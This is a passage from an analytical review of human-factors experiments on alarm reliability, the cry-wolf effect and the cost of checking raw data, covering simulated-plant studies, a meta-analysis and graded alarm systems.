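A wish to avoid misses doesn't explain everything in experiment 2 either. People made more wrong decisions about containers with a green light as the NPV fell. Since they almost never reworked these containers blindly, nearly all of those errors must have been faulty containers that they let pass without checking. Someone who wanted to avoid a miss but had no time for an eight-second check could have reworked the container in two clicks. Almost nobody did, which suggests a reluctance to contradict the system without evidence. Most plausibly, both tendencies are at work, but none of these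 experiments measures how much each contributes.

Another possibility, which none of them tests, is that people may find it harder to justify ignoring an alarm, to themselves or to an experimenter, when they could have checked it. Ignoring it then means choosing not to look, as well as betting that the alarm is false.

### Other experiments with validity information

Bliss's 2003 review of his own studies had already found the same general effect. Manzey and colleagues report that between 0% and 12% of his participants were extreme responders when they had validity information, compared with up to 52% when they did not. The PPVs in those studies ranged only from 0.50 to 0.75. In experiment 1, 11 of the 23 people (48%) at PPVs of 0.5 and 0.7 were extreme responders, which is close to Bliss's maximum of 52%.

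The two ranges may overlap. The roughly 10% of extreme responders that Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 would fit equally well in the range for people with validity information and the range for people without it. The ranges also come from separate studies, so other differences between the studies could have affected the results.

Experiment 2 extends the finding to PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3, where nobody ignored nearly all the alarms. It also suggests that the finding may not hold for very good alarms, since 5 of the 16 people (31%) at a PPV of 0.9 were extreme responders despite access to the heat image.

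Bliss, Jeans and Prioux (1996), in *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity and Alarm System Reliability Information*, had 100 students respond to computer alarms while doing a continuous tracking task. Students who got real-time information about whether each alarm was valid responded less often than the others, but more appropriately. By contrast, students who had information beforehand about the alarm system's overall reliability responded more often.

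When people respond to fewer alarms, the cause may be better information rather than a cry-wolf effect, and we can't tell which from the response rate alone. Suppose someone checks every alarm at a PPV of 0.3 and reworks only the faulty containers. They respond to 30% of the alarms, the same rate as someone who guesses but matches their response rate to the PPV. The person who checks is right every time, while the guesser is right 58% of the time.

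Bustamante (2005), in *A signal detection analysis of the effects of workload, task-critical and likelihood information*, measured this difference directly through participants' sensitivity, their ability to distinguish true alarms from false ones. The alarm system had a PPV of 0.18, well below those in Bliss's review. Task-critical information improved sensitivity, and alarms that indicated how likely a problem was also improved it. The size of the benefit depended on the workload. Manzey and colleagues treat this as a study of alarm validity information and find the improvement unsurprising, since people who learn more about an alarm should judge it better.

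Gérard and Manzey (2010) had already reported that people were less prone to the cry-wolf effect when they could check alarms against raw data. Schuler lists their study among those that used scoring to make one task primary and the other secondary. The 2014 experiments gave the tasks equal importance, so the benefit of raw data doesn't appear to depend on how the tasks are prioritized. But Manzey worked on both studies, so the later one isn't an independent replication.

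Validity information helped in all of these studies, but the kind of information differed. In the plant simulation, people had to give up eight seconds of other work to fetch it. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, they gave up points for a longer look at a picture they had already seen, which could still leave them unsure. The real-time information in the 1996 study seems to have come with the alarm, and an alarm that indicates how likely a problem is includes the extra information in its signal.

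Researchers can measure how well people use information that comes with an alarm, but they can measure whether people will bother to get it only if people have to fetch it themselves. The evidence on whether people bother comes mainly from Manzey's laboratory and from Wiczorek and Meyer, and Wiczorek also worked on the plant experiments. Bliss's low rates of extreme responding don't show how often people would have made the effort to check.

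### Limits of the laboratory task

The participants in experiment 2 were students, with an average age of 27, who worked on a simulation for a small bonus. They had no professional experience with the alarms and would not have to answer for a faulty product. They also knew exactly what each mistake would cost them, whereas real operators rarely know the risks in detail.

Seeing a check button on the screen may have made participants think they should use it. Training could have strengthened this habit, because a buzzer sounded after every mistake and participants had no other work to do. If they could already check during training, doing so required only a little patience and reliably prevented the buzzer. They may have carried the habit into the measured blocks, where checking took time from other work.

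An operator who must shut down a production line to comply, rather than click twice, has good reason to look at the raw data first even if the alarm is right nine times in ten. The difference in checking between low and high PPVs could therefore be smaller in practice. But in real workplaces a miss is often much worse than a needless response, which gives operators even more reason to check a doubtful alarm before ignoring it.

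The heat image was never wrong, and Manzey and colleagues leave open how much a check has to reduce uncertainty for people to behave this way. Following a less accurate image could even lead to worse decisions than ignoring every alarm. Suppose the image were right only 80% of the time, whether or not the container was faulty. At a PPV of 0.1, someone who checked every alarm and followed the image would be right 80% of the time, while someone who ignored every alarm would be right 90% of the time and could spend the checking time on other work.

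## What a check costs and when it is worth making

A check is worth the effort if it prevents a large enough loss. Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checks at low PPVs "over-checking". To judge whether that is right, we need to compare the points lost by making a check with the points lost through the mistakes it prevents. For the check, the paper gives only its length, eight seconds.

### The rule for a single alarm

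As before, p is the PPV, and M and F are the losses from a miss and a needless response, here relative to the right decision. Let k be the loss from making a check, and assume that a check always reveals the truth.

| Response | Average loss per alarm |
|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | p × M |
| Comply blindly | (1 − p) × F |
| Check first | k |

The operator should check only if k is smaller than both of the other losses, which means that the PPV has to lie between two limits:

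k ÷ M < p < 1 − k ÷ F

The operator does better to ignore every alarm when the PPV is below the lower limit, and to comply with every alarm when it is above the upper limit. For example, if a miss costs 100, a needless response 20 and a check 5, checking is worthwhile at PPVs between 0.05 and 0.75. If the check costs 15, it is worthwhile only between 0.15 and 0.25. Once the cost of a check, k, reaches M × F ÷ (M + F), which is about 16.7 here, the two limits meet and no alarm is worth checking.

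The lower limit depends on the harm of a miss, and the upper limit on the harm of a needless response. So when a miss would be more harmful, it is worth checking more of the alarms that are probably false, but not more of those that are probably true, because someone who responds to an alarm without checking it can't miss a real problem.

The rule applies a general idea about attention. Engineering models of how people supervise machines assume that people choose what information to look at based on its expected value and the effort needed to get to it, according to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*.

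In the simulated plant, a right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so M and F were both 4. A check was worth making only if it cost less than four times the smaller of p and 1 − p. That limit was 0.4 points at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9, 1.2 points at 0.3 and 0.7, and 2 points at 0.5.

### What eight seconds cost in the plant

Manzey and colleagues didn't put a price in points on a check, but we can estimate one from their figures in two ways.

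One way to value the time a check takes is by the points a person could have earned in it. In experiment 1, where nobody could check, people in the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less sent an average of 74.7 correct orders in a block of about 13 minutes. At 1.5 points per order, they earned about 0.14 points per second. If all ordering stops during a check, an eight-second check loses about 1.15 points. Checking then gives a net gain only at PPVs between 0.29 and 0.71. The gain is close to zero at 0.3 and 0.7, and at 0.1 checking loses nearly three times as many points as it saves.

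This estimate depends on how long a block lasted. Wiczorek and Manzey report 7.5 containers per minute, which is consistent with 100 containers in 13 minutes. Manzey and colleagues report about six per minute, which would make a block last nearly 17 minutes. Making a check would then mean giving up about 0.9 points, and it would be worth making at PPVs between 0.22 and 0.78, so still not at 0.1.

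The other estimate uses the number of orders people actually lost. In the same three groups, the average fell from 74.7 orders in experiment 1 to 60.5 in experiment 2, a loss of about 14 orders, worth about 21 points. These groups saw an average of 47 red lights per block and checked almost all of them, so they lost about 0.45 points per check. Excluding the red lights they didn't check would raise this figure and including the green lights they did check would lower it, so 0.5 points is a reasonable upper limit. If each check loses 0.5 points, checking is worthwhile at PPVs between about 0.13 and 0.87.

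The table shows how much an operator gains or loses on average by checking an alarm, compared with the better of the two blind responses.

| PPV | Loss per alarm without checking | Gain from a check that costs 1.15 | Gain from a check that costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.75 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | +0.05 | +0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | +0.85 | +1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | +0.05 | +0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.75 | −0.1 |

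At a PPV of 0.1, a block contains about 42 alarms. At the higher loss per check, someone who checks every alarm instead of ignoring them all ends up about 31 points behind, or the value of 21 correct orders. At the lower loss per check, they end up about four points behind, or fewer than three orders. "Over-checking" fairly describes the first result but exaggerates the second.

### Why the two estimates differ

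In experiment 2, 47 checks of eight seconds each would take up about 380 of the 780 seconds in a block. That would leave about 400 seconds for 60.5 orders, or 6.6 seconds per order, compared with 10.4 seconds in experiment 1. Either the checks took much less than eight seconds, or people worked faster between them.

People with little else to do may have let the three seconds before each new request pass. Those who had just lost time to a check could make some of it up by clicking for the next request at once, and may have done so. The larger bonus may have helped too.

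The lower estimate therefore measures the points lost to checking by people who worked faster to make up much of the lost time. It assumes that without checks they would have worked at the slower pace of experiment 1. If they could have kept up the faster pace for the whole block, eight seconds of ordering would have been worth about 1.8 points, and even the checks at a PPV of 0.3 would have lost points. So people at low PPVs probably checked too often to earn the most points possible, but it is much less clear that they would have earned more in practice without the check button.

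In the quality-control task, a check could also lose points if it was still open when the next container arrived, though Manzey and colleagues don't say whether containers kept arriving during a check. Letting a container through unseen loses about 3.2 points on average at a PPV of 0.9, and about 0.2 points at a PPV of 0.1.

On this account, checks really were more burdensome at high PPVs. That might explain part of the asymmetry in experiment 2, but probably not all of it, because Günzler and Manzey found much the same asymmetry with two other tasks.

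People's choices would also roughly fit the rule if they especially disliked misses. If a check uses up 1.15 points, the higher figure, checking is worthwhile at a PPV of 0.1 for anyone who feels a miss is at least 11.5 points worse than a correct decision, which is nearly three times the official difference. The highest PPV at which checking is worthwhile stays at 0.71. Someone with these preferences should therefore check at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7 and comply without checking at 0.9, which is close to what people did. But almost any behaviour looks rational if we can choose the person's preferences afterwards. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure separately how much participants minded a miss.

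The evidence that people checked too much is stronger for green lights. At an NPV of 0.93, about 7% of containers with a green light are faulty, so letting one pass loses an average of 0.28 points. Both estimates of the checking cost are higher than that, yet people checked about 40% of these containers.

### Schuler's optimal strategy

Schuler's dissertation presents an optimal strategy, credited to Yang (2024), that uses the same limits. It starts from two sums. M is the value of a hit plus the penalty for a miss, and F is the value of a correct rejection plus the penalty for a false alarm. Each sum includes both parts because an operator who misses a fault in the plant loses two points and also fails to earn two. Counting only the penalty would make checks seem half as valuable as they are.

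Schuler illustrates the strategy with a case in which all four values are equal and a check costs half that amount. Checking is then worthwhile at PPVs between 0.25 and 0.75. The equivalent check in the plant would cost one point, which is close to the higher of the two estimates.

Between the two limits, according to the dissertation, the operator should comply at a rate that matches the PPV and otherwise cross-check. If complying means acting without checking, this doesn't follow from the equations, because every alarm between the limits is worth checking. But an operator who checks them all acts only on the true ones, and so complies at a rate that matches the PPV.

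The strategy also covers checks that take too much away from other work to be worth making at any PPV. In Schuler's own experiment, participants had to leave a tracking task to look at images that showed whether a threat was present. They could earn up to five points for a correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, so M and F were both 5. Tracking scores averaged 3.97 points lower in trials with a check than in trials without one. A check would therefore be worth making only if the PPV were both above 0.794 and below 0.206, which is impossible. The best strategy was never to check, to comply with every alarm when the PPV was above 0.5, and to ignore every alarm when it was below 0.5.

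The estimate that a check loses 3.97 points may be too high. Participants chose when to check, and they checked more in the early trials, when they had less practice at tracking, so inexperience could explain part of the difference in scores. But a check would not be worth making at any PPV unless it lost less than 2.5 points, so the conclusion would change only if the true loss were less than two-thirds of the estimate.

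Schuler tried to balance the points gained and lost through checking, but acknowledges that participants lost more than expected. If the designer of an experiment can misjudge this loss, participants will find it even harder to estimate. In both experiments, they knew how many points a correct decision could earn, but nobody told them how many points they would lose through work missed while checking. They had to work this out while doing two tasks at once.

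### Experiment 3: a longer check

In experiment 3, Manzey and colleagues made checking slower. Sixty students, 12 at each PPV, did the same two tasks as in experiment 2, but one image was no longer enough to tell whether a container was faulty. The students had to check the temperature, then select the container again, open a pressure display, wait another two seconds and compare the pressure with its target value. A full check now took about 14 seconds. After training, the students completed only one block of 100 containers.

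The researchers expected people to check less, especially when almost all the alarms were false. At the pace of experiment 1, people earn about two points in 14 seconds of ordering, which is the most a check can save in this task. If we instead scale up the lower estimate of 0.5 points, the longer check gives up nearly 0.9 points and is worthwhile only at PPVs between about 0.22 and 0.78. On either estimate, people at a PPV of 0.1 should have stopped checking.

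Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7 and became much less common only at 0.9. Only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms, one each at PPVs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Six of the 12 participants at a PPV of 0.9 and two of the 12 at 0.7 acted on nearly every alarm without checking.

The paper's abstract goes too far in describing the effect of access to raw data as "independent of the effort needed for cross-checkings of alarms". People checked fewer alarms in experiment 3 than in experiment 2. The difference was small but statistically significant (p < 0.04, partial eta squared = 0.034), and it accounted for about 3% of the variation in checking that the PPV didn't explain. The fall was similar at all PPVs. The paper's general discussion more accurately reports a small reduction in all conditions.

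Checks of green lights fell more (partial eta squared = 0.085), as the rule predicts, because checking a green light often saves very little. In three of the five groups, it saved less than 0.6 points on average, so even a modest increase in the points charged for a check could outweigh the saving. At the lowest NPV, 0.41, two of the 12 participants reworked more than 90% of green-light containers without checking them. Almost nobody did this in experiment 2, although reworking was the better choice without a check.

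The number of orders is harder to explain. Participants sent an average of 59.0 correct orders, compared with 58.8 in the first block of experiment 2, even though each check took six seconds longer and they made only slightly fewer checks. Someone who made 40 checks of 14 seconds in a 13-minute block would have less than four seconds for each of 59 orders, which is hardly enough time to read two numbers, subtract them, type the answer and click.

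Perhaps practised participants checked much faster than the stated times, or the containers waited while a check was open and the block lasted longer as a result. In either case, the longer check would have been less of a burden than its length suggests. Participants would have had little reason to change their behaviour, and experiment 3 would be a weak test of whether people respond to the burden of a check.

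If the containers didn't wait, the small fall in checking could have happened without anyone deciding that checks weren't worth making. The next container would usually come and go during a 14-second check, so a person couldn't check two alarms in a row.

### Experiment 4: more competing work

In experiment 4, the check was back to about eight seconds, but the participants, another 60 students, also had to do the coolant task. There were again 12 people at each PPV and one measured block.

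This changed people's behaviour more than the longer check had. Checking was the most common response only at PPVs of 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.7, people complied with most alarms without checking, whereas in experiment 2 they had checked most of them. Manzey and colleagues report that at 0.1, participants ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. The cry-wolf effect had returned even though people could still check the raw data.

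The three people who ignored nearly all alarms are not strong evidence by themselves. None of the 16 people at this PPV did so in experiment 2, but if people in both experiments were equally likely to do so, there would still be about a 7% chance that all three would be in experiment 4. The difference in average checking between experiments 2 and 4 is more convincing. It had a partial eta squared of 0.133, about four times that of the longer check, and it varied significantly with the PPV.

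People also checked fewer green lights. At an NPV of 0.93, they checked about 9%, compared with about 40% in experiment 2. Even at 0.72, they checked only about 30%. A check at an NPV of 0.93 saves just 0.28 points, so busy participants came closer to the best strategy at that NPV than participants with more time did.

The asymmetry in checking between low and high PPVs weakened but didn't disappear. Ignoring an alarm at a PPV of 0.3 carries the same risk of a mistake as complying with one at 0.7, yet people still checked significantly more at 0.3.

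### Why other work might matter more than the length of a check

The extra task also made time more valuable. In experiment 4, participants completed an average of 49.7 correct orders and 11.8 rounds of coolant, worth about 163 points. In the first block of experiment 2, orders brought in about 88 points. Participants therefore earned an average of about 1.7 points every eight seconds in experiment 4 and 0.9 points in experiment 2, counting the time they spent on checks in both cases.

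By this measure, the value of eight seconds rose by a factor of about 1.9. The longer check in experiment 3 made each check take 1.75 times as long. The increases are similar, but the extra work reduced checking much more, so something other than average points per second seems to matter.

Spare time could explain the difference. If participants in experiments 2 and 3 had time to spare, they could make longer checks without falling behind. A third task fills that time, so each check takes time away from other work.

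Interruptions may also have set participants back more in experiment 4. Someone who leaves the ordering task for a few seconds only has to redo a subtraction, while someone who leaves the coolant task has to remember which valve comes next, and any delay postpones the points for the entire round. Participants averaged about 66 seconds per round, compared with a minimum of 40, so they did lose time between steps.

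Participants may also have carried over a habit of checking from training, when waiting carried no penalty. This applied to both experiments, but in experiment 4 the new task would have made the change from training to the measured block much more noticeable. A busy person may also have less attention left for deciding whether an alarm is worth checking, and so rely on its track record instead.

The instructions could also explain this. Participants had to give all tasks equal priority, and the alarms were one of two tasks in experiment 2 and one of three in experiment 4. Someone who followed the instructions would give the alarms a smaller share of their attention in experiment 4, even without feeling any pressure. The experiment can't separate this from the effects of workload.

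The comparisons between experiments are also limited because researchers randomly assigned participants to a PPV within each experiment, but not to the experiments themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The analyses also compare one block in experiments 3 and 4 with the average of two blocks in experiment 2. People ignored fewer alarms in the second block of experiment 2, so part of the apparent fall in checking could come from participants in experiments 3 and 4 having less practice. Finally, two lengths of check are too few to show how long a check can get before people give up, which could be 20 seconds or two minutes.

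Manzey and colleagues conclude that designers can reduce the cry-wolf effect considerably by providing raw data that operators can check easily and by keeping workload moderate. Experiment 4 provides reasonable support for the advice about workload. The advice about easy checks is also sensible, but experiment 3 provides little evidence for it, since people still made checks that took almost twice as long.

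### Other studies of workload

Two earlier studies seem to disagree about the effect of workload. In *Behavioural implications of alarm mistrust as a function of task workload*, Bliss and Dunn (2000) found that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect, so people responded to fewer alarms. In *Understanding the effect of workload on automation use for younger and older adults*, McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) found that a heavier workload made people comply more with a decision aid. Manzey and colleagues describe both results and cite a 2004 study by Biros, Daly and Gunsch that also found more compliance under a heavier workload.

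The difference makes sense if workload makes checking harder. People who stop checking must either ignore the alarm or aid or follow it, and the better choice depends on how often it has been right. Bliss and Dunn found that people ignored more alarms where false alarms were frequent. The aids in the other two studies were right about 60–70% of the time, so following them was the better choice. Experiment 4 shows both changes in a single task, where people ignored more alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and complied with more at 0.7.

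This also means that checking less under a heavy workload isn't necessarily a failure. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) point out that verifying automated advice as little as possible can be a strategy for managing workload. Whether the strategy is good depends on what the operator does with the time saved and how serious a mistake would be. In a control room, an operator with too much to do may be dealing with a developing emergency, which is also when a missed alarm could do the most harm.

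### Experiments that put a price on checking

A more direct test is to vary only the cost of a check. Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) came close to this in a study of 16 adults aged 18–28 and 16 aged 65–74, who did a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. The researchers varied both the cost of an error and the cost of verification. They measured reliance as the share of trials in which a person agreed with the aid without doing the count, which is a broader definition than elsewhere in alarm research.

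People relied on the aid less when errors cost more, as the rule predicts. But according to the abstract, they relied on it more when verification was cheaper. The rule predicts the opposite, since a cheaper check gives people more reason to count for themselves. The abstract may state this result backwards, so the study is not clear evidence of how the price of a check affects whether people make it.

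Its other findings are easier to interpret. Participants generally depended on the aid too little, and younger adults adjusted more to the changing costs than older adults did. The first finding is consistent with the over-checking in the simulated plant. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) also notes that people who use diagnostic aids typically perform below the best possible level because they tend to use the aids too little. The plant participants were mostly in their twenties, so the age difference is another reason to be careful about applying their results to an older workforce.

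In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, students could give up two points for a longer look at a picture, and a right answer was worth 20 points more than a wrong one. If the second look had been perfect and the first had revealed nothing, checking would have raised their expected score at any PPV between 0.1 and 0.9. All the systems tested fell within that range, so frequent checking would have been a good strategy. But the deduction was always two points, and the students had already seen the picture for one second, so the results don't show how the size of the deduction affects how often people check.

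The simulated plant would be well suited to such an experiment. Researchers could tell participants how many points each check deducts, vary that deduction from zero to more than two points, and pause all other tasks during a check. To maximize points, a participant should check only when the deduction is below 0.4 points at a PPV of 0.1, or below 2 points at a PPV of 0.5. If people kept checking at deductions well above these limits, researchers could measure how many points they would give up to avoid a miss. Repeating the test with and without the coolant task would show whether workload reduces checking even when the deduction is the same.

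## How checking varies with reliability, practice and graded alarms

The simulated-plant experiments all used the same basic set-up, and the measured part of each lasted about half an hour at most. Schuler went further by pooling results from many studies and by following people from their first encounter with an alarm.

### Checking across 22 studies

Schuler searched six digital libraries for experiments published between 1996 and mid-2021 in which people did at least two tasks at once, one of them with help from an imperfect alarm or similar aid. Schuler screened the 20,485 different records this found, followed up references, and ended up with 22 articles with usable data. Schuler then fitted straight lines to show how people's responses changed with the aid's PPV and NPV.

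| Response | Articles | Data points | Average rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying blindly with an alarm | 12 | 93 | 44% | +0.74 |
| Checking an alarm | 3 | 21 | 59% | −0.52 |
| Relying blindly on an "all is well" signal | 9 | 82 | 60% | +0.89 |
| Checking an "all is well" signal | 2 | 20 | 35% | −0.90 |

The slope is the change in a response, in percentage points, for each one-point rise in the PPV or NPV. For example, if the PPV rises from 50% to 60%, blind compliance rises by about 7 points and checking falls by about 5. The two lines for alarms cross at a PPV of about 70%, and the two lines for "all is well" signals cross at an NPV of about 60%. People check more often than they follow the signal blindly below these values, and less often above them.

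The line for blind compliance is based on 12 articles, but the line for checking alarms is based on only 21 data points from three articles. The three plant experiments with a check button have 15 conditions in total, so if Schuler included them, they supplied most of those data points. At least nine of the 12 articles on blind compliance contributed no data on checking alarms, so the point where the lines cross partly reflects a comparison of different people doing different tasks. A straight line also doesn't show how checking varied in the plant experiments, where it stayed level up to a PPV of 0.7 in experiment 2 and was highest at middle PPVs in experiment 4.

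Schuler concludes that people check appropriately, because the crossing point is close to a threshold that Wickens and Dixon found in 2007. They estimated from 35 data points in 20 studies that an aid does more good than harm only if it is right at least 70% of the time. But they compared people with an aid to people without one, so their estimate is weak evidence about when someone with an aid should check it. Their 70% is also the share of all signals that are right, not the PPV. With a base rate of 5%, the plant's alarm system is right about 61% of the time overall, even though nine in ten of its red lights are false.

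A better test is the rule that compares the loss from making a check with the losses the check prevents. Under that rule, people should stop checking at 70% only if the loss from a check is 30% of the loss from a needless response. Checks also aren't worth making when the PPV is below the rule's lower limit, yet on Schuler's line people check most when the PPV is lowest. That could still be appropriate if checks caused very little loss or misses were very harmful, but we can't tell from the crossing point whether either was true.

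### Learning from feedback

Schuler's own experiment is a more direct test, because we can compare what people did with the strategy that would have earned the most points. 125 students played drone operators, 25 at each of five PPVs. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair while an automated aid announced whether there was a threat. To check the aid, they had to leave the tracking display and look at four images, one of which showed a human figure if the threat was real.

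Unlike the plant's operators, these students started without knowing how reliable the aid was. They had to learn it from feedback after each of 100 ten-second trials.

By Schuler's calculation, checking was never worthwhile here, so it was always best to respond without checking. The table compares the first 25 trials with the last 25.

| PPV | Best response | Alarms checked, first quarter | Alarms checked, last quarter | Best response used, first quarter | Best response used, last quarter |
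|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | ignore | 66% | 59% | 8% | 36% |
| 0.33 | ignore | 63% | 54% | 5% | 28% |
| 0.46 | ignore | 85% | 65% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.57 | comply | 65% | 40% | 30% | 53% |
| 0.67 | comply | 65% | 44% | 34% | 54% |

Every group moved towards the best strategy, but none got close to it. Of the 125 students, the number who used the best response for at least 90% of alarms rose from 5 in the first quarter of the experiment to 24 in the last. The number who checked at least 90% of alarms fell only from 59 to 45. Most of the change came in the first half of the experiment, so more trials of the same kind might not have closed the gap.

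The students learned faster about "all is well" signals, which were right at least 75% of the time in every group. The number who trusted nearly all of them without checking rose from 12 to 45.

People may have kept checking partly because each check seemed to take little time. Students spent about 90% of their time on the tracking display, or roughly two seconds away from it per check. But the estimated loss was about four of the ten tracking points available in a trial, because the circle drifted while they looked away. Schuler's calculation also credits a check with the full five points for finding a threat, although students lost half a point for every second they took to report one.

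The PPV had little effect on how often students checked alarms (p = 0.097), which is hard to reconcile with the slope in the meta-analysis. The group with a PPV of 0.46 checked the most. Schuler suggests that they were especially uncertain because their alarms were right about half the time. But this group also checked 81% of "all is well" signals in the first quarter, more than any other group, even though those signals were right 87% of the time. They had barely had time to learn the aid's record by then, so the group may simply have included more people who liked to check.

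This group was also the only one in which blind compliance rose when ignoring the alarms would have been better. At a PPV of 0.46, ignoring an alarm earns an average of 2.7 points and complying earns 2.3, a small difference that would be very hard to notice from feedback on a few dozen alarms.

At the two lowest PPVs, students learned to ignore about a third of alarms without checking them, which hardly anyone did in experiment 2 of the plant simulation. Besides the greater loss from each check, there are two likely reasons for the difference. Students earned no points when they missed a threat but didn't lose any either, so a miss may have felt less serious. They also found out immediately when they had been right to ignore a false alarm, whereas the plant's operators got no feedback during the measured blocks.

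Total scores rose by about 40 to 50 points, out of 375 per quarter, between the first and last quarters in every group. Nearly all of the gain came from tracking. Some of it must be due to practice with the joystick, so it can't all be due to better decisions about when to check. The two groups with the lowest PPVs scored highest overall. Schuler links this to their strategies, but those groups also had fewer real threats and so lost fewer points for slow reports.

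### Practice with more reliable aids

All the alarms in Schuler's experiment were poor. Sanchez and colleagues (2014) studied a much better aid in two experiments with a simulated farm vehicle, one comparing age groups and the other comparing levels of farming experience. As Schuler describes their work, people did a tracking task while an aid warned of possible collisions, and they could follow the aid, ignore it or check for themselves. The aid was right in 95.4% of the 240 events, which lasted 15 seconds each, so it made about 11 errors in an hour.

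Sanchez and colleagues recorded the share of people who checked at each event, which shows changes that a session average would hide. They concluded that people adapted sensibly and moved towards the best performance with experience. With so few errors, someone has to use the aid for quite a while before its record is informative. Schuler also cites the study as evidence that experts are less willing than novices to follow an imperfect aid when they can do the task themselves. The students in most of these experiments may therefore check less than experienced operators would.

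Two later studies by Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that people learn slowly how reliable an aid is, and react more strongly when it gets worse than when it improves. Participants classified vessels in a maritime simulation and had no other task. In the 2022 study, people accepted the aid's advice slightly more often when its reliability rose from 55% to 95%, but their acceptance changed more when its reliability fell from 95% to 55%. In the 2023 study, people used the aid too little at first and were slow to correct this. If the same applies to alarms, operators will keep checking for some time after an alarm becomes more reliable.

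### Telling people how reliable the alarm is

A designer could speed up this learning by telling people the alarm's record, but it matters which figures the designer gives. Schuler reanalysed data from a 2020 experiment by Du and colleagues, which used the same drone task. Sixty students each worked with a poorer aid and a better one for 50 trials. One group of 20 knew the share of all signals that were right, another the PPV and NPV, and a third the hit rate and the correct rejection rate (the share of safe cases in which the aid stayed quiet).

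The poorer aid was right 74% of the time overall, with a PPV of only 0.54 but an NPV of 0.92. The table shows how often each group checked in the second half of the trials with this aid.

| What people knew | Alarms checked | "All is well" signals checked |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all signals that were right | 68% | 49% |
| PPV and NPV | 74% | 14% |
| Hit rate and correct rejection rate | 65% | 64% |

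People who knew the PPV and NPV checked the signals that were often wrong and mostly left the others alone. The overall figure of 74% overstates the reliability of the alarms and understates that of the "all is well" signals. The hit rate and correct rejection rate help with this decision only if one also knows the base rate, which the students had to estimate. Even doctors struggle with this kind of calculation. In a 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 48 physicians worked out the predictive value of a medical test correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients.

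Schuler then ran a new experiment to test whether stating the PPV and NPV is better than saying nothing. Three groups of 26 students used an aid with a PPV of 0.67 and an NPV of 0.75. One group was told nothing, one got the two values as percentages, and one got them as counts. All three checked about 65% of alarms at the start and 40–43% at the end, and their total scores did not differ significantly. The information may have helped students adapt a little faster, because the informed groups were checking 40% or less by the third quarter, when the uninformed group was still checking 51%. But the uninformed group came from the earlier experiment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

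Because the students got feedback after every trial, telling them the PPV probably added little. Outside the laboratory, operators often don't find out whether an alarm was true, particularly if they ignored it, so a stated PPV could be much more useful there. But to decide whether to check, an operator also needs to know what a check costs. The informed students weren't told this, and at the end they still checked about 40% of alarms, when by Schuler's calculation they should have checked none.

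### An alarm's average record and the case at hand

A more basic limit of a stated PPV is that it applies equally to every alarm, so it can help people choose a general policy but not tell a true alarm from a false one.

An ordinary alarm has one threshold and shows the same red light whether the sensor reading is just over it or far beyond it. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm system, has two or more thresholds, so it gives some information about the particular case. In the simplest version, green means that all is well, yellow means that there might be a problem, and red means that there probably is one. Each extra stage makes the information more specific (Balaud and Manzey, 2015).

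Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms in 1988. They expected these alarms to be especially useful to people who could check the raw data, because they could comply with red alarms immediately and check only the uncertain yellow ones.

In a version of the plant simulation, 30 of 100 containers are faulty. An ordinary alarm shows 68 red lights, of which 29 are true, so its PPV is 0.43. An operator who can't check makes the fewest wrong decisions by ignoring every red light, which lets all 30 faulty containers through. Knowing the exact PPV doesn't improve on this. If a second threshold splits the same 68 alerts into 16 red alarms, 14 of them true, and 52 yellow warnings, 15 of them true, the operator can comply with the red alarms and ignore the yellow warnings, which reduces wrong decisions from 30 to 18.

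The grading still comes from the same sensor as the alarm. If a fault makes the sensor read too high, a good container can get a red light indicating high confidence, and the operator can't tell from the colour that anything is wrong. Raw data can reveal the error if they don't depend on the faulty sensor.

### Directing checks to the uncertain cases

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested whether people use graded alarms as Sorkin and colleagues expected. They divided 60 participants into four groups, two with the ordinary alarm and two with the three-stage version. In each pair, only one group could check. To check, a participant opened a picture of the container and saw whether it had 15 green marks or, if it was faulty, 16. Participants also ordered chemicals, as in the earlier experiments.

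| Alert | PPV | Complied with, no check available | Checked, when possible | Complied with blindly, when checks were possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary red alarm | 0.43 | about two-thirds | 92% | 1% |
| Graded: yellow warning | 0.29 | 31% | 92% | 1% |
| Graded: red alarm | 0.88 | 99% | 37% | 63% |

People treated the two grades of alert, red alarms and yellow warnings, differently. When they could not check the raw data, they complied with nearly all the red alarms and ignored most of the yellow warnings. When they could, they checked almost every yellow warning but complied with most red alarms without checking.

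This roughly fits the scoring. A wrong decision lost two points, and only two of the 16 red alarms in a block were false, so checking a red alarm saved 0.25 points on average. Checking a yellow warning saved about 0.6. If making a check lost more than 0.25 points but less than about 0.6, the best strategy was to check only the warnings. People still checked more than a third of the red alarms.

When people could check, they made about equally few wrong decisions with either kind of alarm, because they checked nearly everything doubtful. People with the graded alarm completed more orders in their other work, whether or not they could check. According to the paper's abstract, being able to check reduced the number of orders only for people with the ordinary alarm, but the test for such a difference showed no sign of it (F = 0.35).

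The graded alarm modestly reduced checking. Based on the rates above, people made about 63 checks per block with the ordinary alarm and about 54 with the graded one. Grading could have saved at most 16 checks here, one for each red alarm. It would save more if the sensor were good enough to put most alerts in a stage that people trust.

The benefit of grading also depends on how conclusive the check is. Wiczorek and Manzey describe a 2008 study by Bustamante in which people with a graded alarm gained nothing from being able to check. Checking in that study still left at least a 12% chance of error, the same as the error rate of the red alarms in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment. They suggest that people may already have learned enough from the graded alarm that checking seemed pointless.

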